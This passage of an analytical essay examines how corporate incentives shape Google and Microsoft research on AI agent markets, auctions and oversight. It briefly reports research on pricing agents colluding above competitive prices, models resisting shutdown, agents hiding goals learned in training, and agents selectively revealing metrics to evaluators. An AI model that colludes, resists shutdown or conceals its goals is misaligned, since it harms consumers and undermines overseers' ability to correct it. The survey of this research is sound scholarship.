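Google's behaviour also complicates the hypothesis. It has published standards that help other companies' agents communicate and make payments, which a company that only wanted to protect its search page would have little reason to do. But these standards don't determine which agents a platform admits or lists first, so Google can support them and still control the ranking.

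The Microsoft economists listed their own employer among the companies that could build a walled garden. A harder test would be whether they argue as firmly for openness where it would hurt Microsoft's business, such as letting customers move an agent, and everything it has learned about them, from Azure to a competing cloud.

### Training, publication rules and data

Training can't explain why Mehta's and Lucier's work on language models diverged, because they had much the same education. Mehta's 2005 doctoral thesis was called *Algorithmic Game Theory*, and a paper from the same year was about how to allocate search ads. In 2010, a year before joining Microsoft as a postdoc, Lucier wrote about how well generalized second-price auctions work, and finished a thesis on mechanism design in 2012.

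The groups' background in mechanism design explains what their work has in common better than business does. A mechanism designer takes each participant's goals as given and asks what the participant will do under different rules. An agent that hides a goal it picked up in training doesn't fit this approach, because nobody can write the goal down. Conferences reinforce the approach, because reviewers at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation know how to judge a theorem about incentives, and a theorist who has one can usually apply it to a currently popular topic.

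*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2025), also on Google Research's page for Renato Paes Leme, considers people who have private preferences and private information about something that matters to everyone. The paper proves that when these preferences and information are complicated enough, no standard mechanism that relies only on what participants report can reach the efficient outcome. Its remedy is to let payments depend on what everyone learns afterwards. The abstract gives two applications, ad auctions and mechanisms based on language models, where the later information comes from how users engage with the result. Engagement is a weaker measure than users' satisfaction after acting on the advice, which Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins proposed in 2024, because people can engage a great deal with an answer that turns out to be bad for them.

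Researchers' own interests also influence which questions they study. Paul Dütting, who worked on the token auction, published several papers in 2025 on contract theory, the study of how to pay someone whose effort you can't observe. The papers have no obvious connection to ads, and dblp lists university co-authors on most of them.

Publication rules explain even less of the pattern, because blocking some papers wouldn't make researchers write about ad auctions. Google published both of its awkward papers, one of them in 2026, after it had tightened its rules for language-model research. A count of published papers would miss any that were blocked, so these two show only that no general ban covered the subject.

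Access to company data seems to matter less than one would expect. Microsoft Research says its postdocs have no corporate duties and can get data on ad auctions, web browsing, Xbox use and employee behaviour, but the papers on language models made little use of such records. Microsoft's simulated market had invented customers, and Google tested its auction for summaries on invented queries. Computing and engineers helped some projects, since economists alone would have struggled to build the simulated market. But access to these resources can't explain the lack of collusion papers in the sample, because a test of collusion needs only two pricing agents and a made-up market.

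### People with other incentives

Academics who don't sell ads chose largely the same questions, which makes revenue a less convincing explanation. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Andrew Koh of MIT devote much of *An Economy of AI Agents* to agents that shop, search and bargain for people, which Microsoft also studies. They report a result from a model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for a partner on behalf of their users. A clone can search through an unlimited number of other clones, but it represents its user slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, the user would do better to meet just two people in person.

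Researchers outside Google, such as the statisticians Han and Dai, studied the same subject, so the question is interesting even to people whose employers don't sell ads. But Han and Dai gave unsponsored text a value of its own, which fits the idea that revenue affects how researchers treat a question more than which question they choose.

Hadfield and Koh also discuss models that resist being shut down, and they stress that developers can't be sure what their agents are optimizing. The sixteen papers mostly don't address these problems. On collusion, Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, among others, in which independent pricing agents arrived at prices above the competitive level. They also report two studies suggesting that some simpler learning algorithms collude by accident. An algorithm that has rarely tried a low price, or tried it at a bad moment, may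 never learn that a low price is profitable, in which case customers pay as much as they would under deliberate collusion.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the companies. A survey chapter is meant to cover more ground than a research paper, and professors have incentives too, since a finding that AI agents fix prices will interest journals and regulators. The two sides are also connected. Microsoft Research lists Yannai Gonczarowski as a postdoc who arrived in 2019 and went on to Harvard, and Nika Haghtalab, one of Hammond's co-authors, as a postdoc who arrived in 2018. Microsoft's *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) cites Hadfield and Koh in its introduction. But Gonczarowski's case suggests that having worked at Microsoft doesn't discourage people from studying collusion.

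Google did pay people to study conflict and collusion, at DeepMind. Seven of the 44 authors on Hammond and colleagues' paper list DeepMind as an affiliation, while none lists Google Research or Microsoft Research. DeepMind's own *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses ways to control markets of AI agents, including auctions that would divide resources fairly, and warns of economic instability and greater inequality. An auction theorist at Google Research could reasonably have left those subjects to colleagues at DeepMind, and this division of labour may explain the gaps in the table as well as revenue does.

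DeepMind's researchers also write conventional auction theory. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers from DeepMind and one from Google Research, studies a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them, so the best agent may lose. In the worst case, a first-price auction achieves 1 − 1/*e* of the maximum welfare, or about 63%.

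The guarantee improves if a good rival is always present:

1. Suppose the second-best agent always values the prompt at no less than a share *α* of the best agent's average value.
2. Competition from that agent keeps the winning bid, and therefore welfare, at or above this floor.
3. Of the remaining share, 1 − *α*, the auction still secures at least 63%.
4. In total it secures *α* + (1 − *α*)(1 − 1/*e*), which is about 82% when *α* is one half.

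In practice, competing agents don't always perform well. If they reach 90% of the best average value only nine times in ten, two agents add nothing to the 63% guarantee, but four raise it to about 74% and sixteen to about 84%. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform could enter its own models to keep the bidding competitive, as supermarkets do with own-brand goods. After the ruling on AdX, the owner of an outside agent might worry about bidding against the company that runs the auction.

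The model assumes that a user pays exactly what the answer is worth, so the user's gain is always zero. A footnote sets aside the possibility that the winning agent also earns money by placing an ad. Google's ad auctions leave out the reader in a similar way. But this model includes no ad sales, and the researchers mostly worked outside the ad business, which suggests that leaving out the user is at least partly a habit of auction theory.

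### What ties to products can add

Advertising also led Google's researchers to a multi-agent risk before AI shopping agents were widely known. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024), another paper on Google Research's page for Paes Leme, shows that when many autobidders adjust their bids to one another, they can end up in either of two stable states, cycle forever, or follow patterns that almost repeat. They can also act as logic gates, the basic components of computers, so there may be no simple way to predict what a large group of them will do.

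This is an example of the "destabilising dynamics" on Hammond's list, found in software that spends money every day. Georgios Piliouras co-wrote both this paper and Hammond's. A university researcher could have proved the same theorems but would have been less likely to know which rules autobidders follow, or that the question mattered.

Work on products can also lead researchers to focus on users. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), listed by Google Research, Mladenov, Tennenholtz and their colleagues argue that most research on recommendations optimizes the next suggestion for one user at a time, at a significant long-term cost to users. They want a system to weigh the interests of users, creators and advertisers openly, using methods from social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. These methods don't require anyone to bid. The proposal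 isn't against Google's interests, since a service such as YouTube needs users to return and creators to keep posting, but it is based on a much broader view of whom a system should serve than the token auction is.

*User Response in Ad Auctions* (2024), by Mehta and co-authors, also takes users into account, but only as a source of later revenue. In its model, as described on Google Research's page for Mehta, people who see bad ads become less likely to click on later ones, so the best auction factors in how showing an ad will affect future clicks.

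Google has also supported research on whether people can still judge AI output, an ability that human oversight depends on. In a 2026 trial that Google Research lists, David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers, chosen at random, an AI drafting assistant for three months, then had all 133 correct a patent application without it. The results were more mixed than an AI company might have hoped. The lawyers who had used the assistant did better on average, but the whole advantage came from the senior ones. Junior lawyers had gained more while using the AI, but without it they showed no average improvement, with more good scores and more poor ones.

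Another paper on the same list, *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (2025), studies oversight in theory by modeling when an agent will tell its evaluator about a useful measure of its work. Agents prefer to reveal measures that identify the hardest tasks and hide those that identify the easiest, a pattern the researchers illustrate with data from ride-sharing platforms. The agents could be drivers or companies, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that chooses which tests to publish.

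The strongest argument for keeping this research inside companies is that they can run experiments nobody else can. Google could show AI answers with ads to one group of people and without ads to a similar group, then measure whether people found what they needed and came back. If Google published the results, researchers like Han and Dai would have a measured value for unsponsored text.
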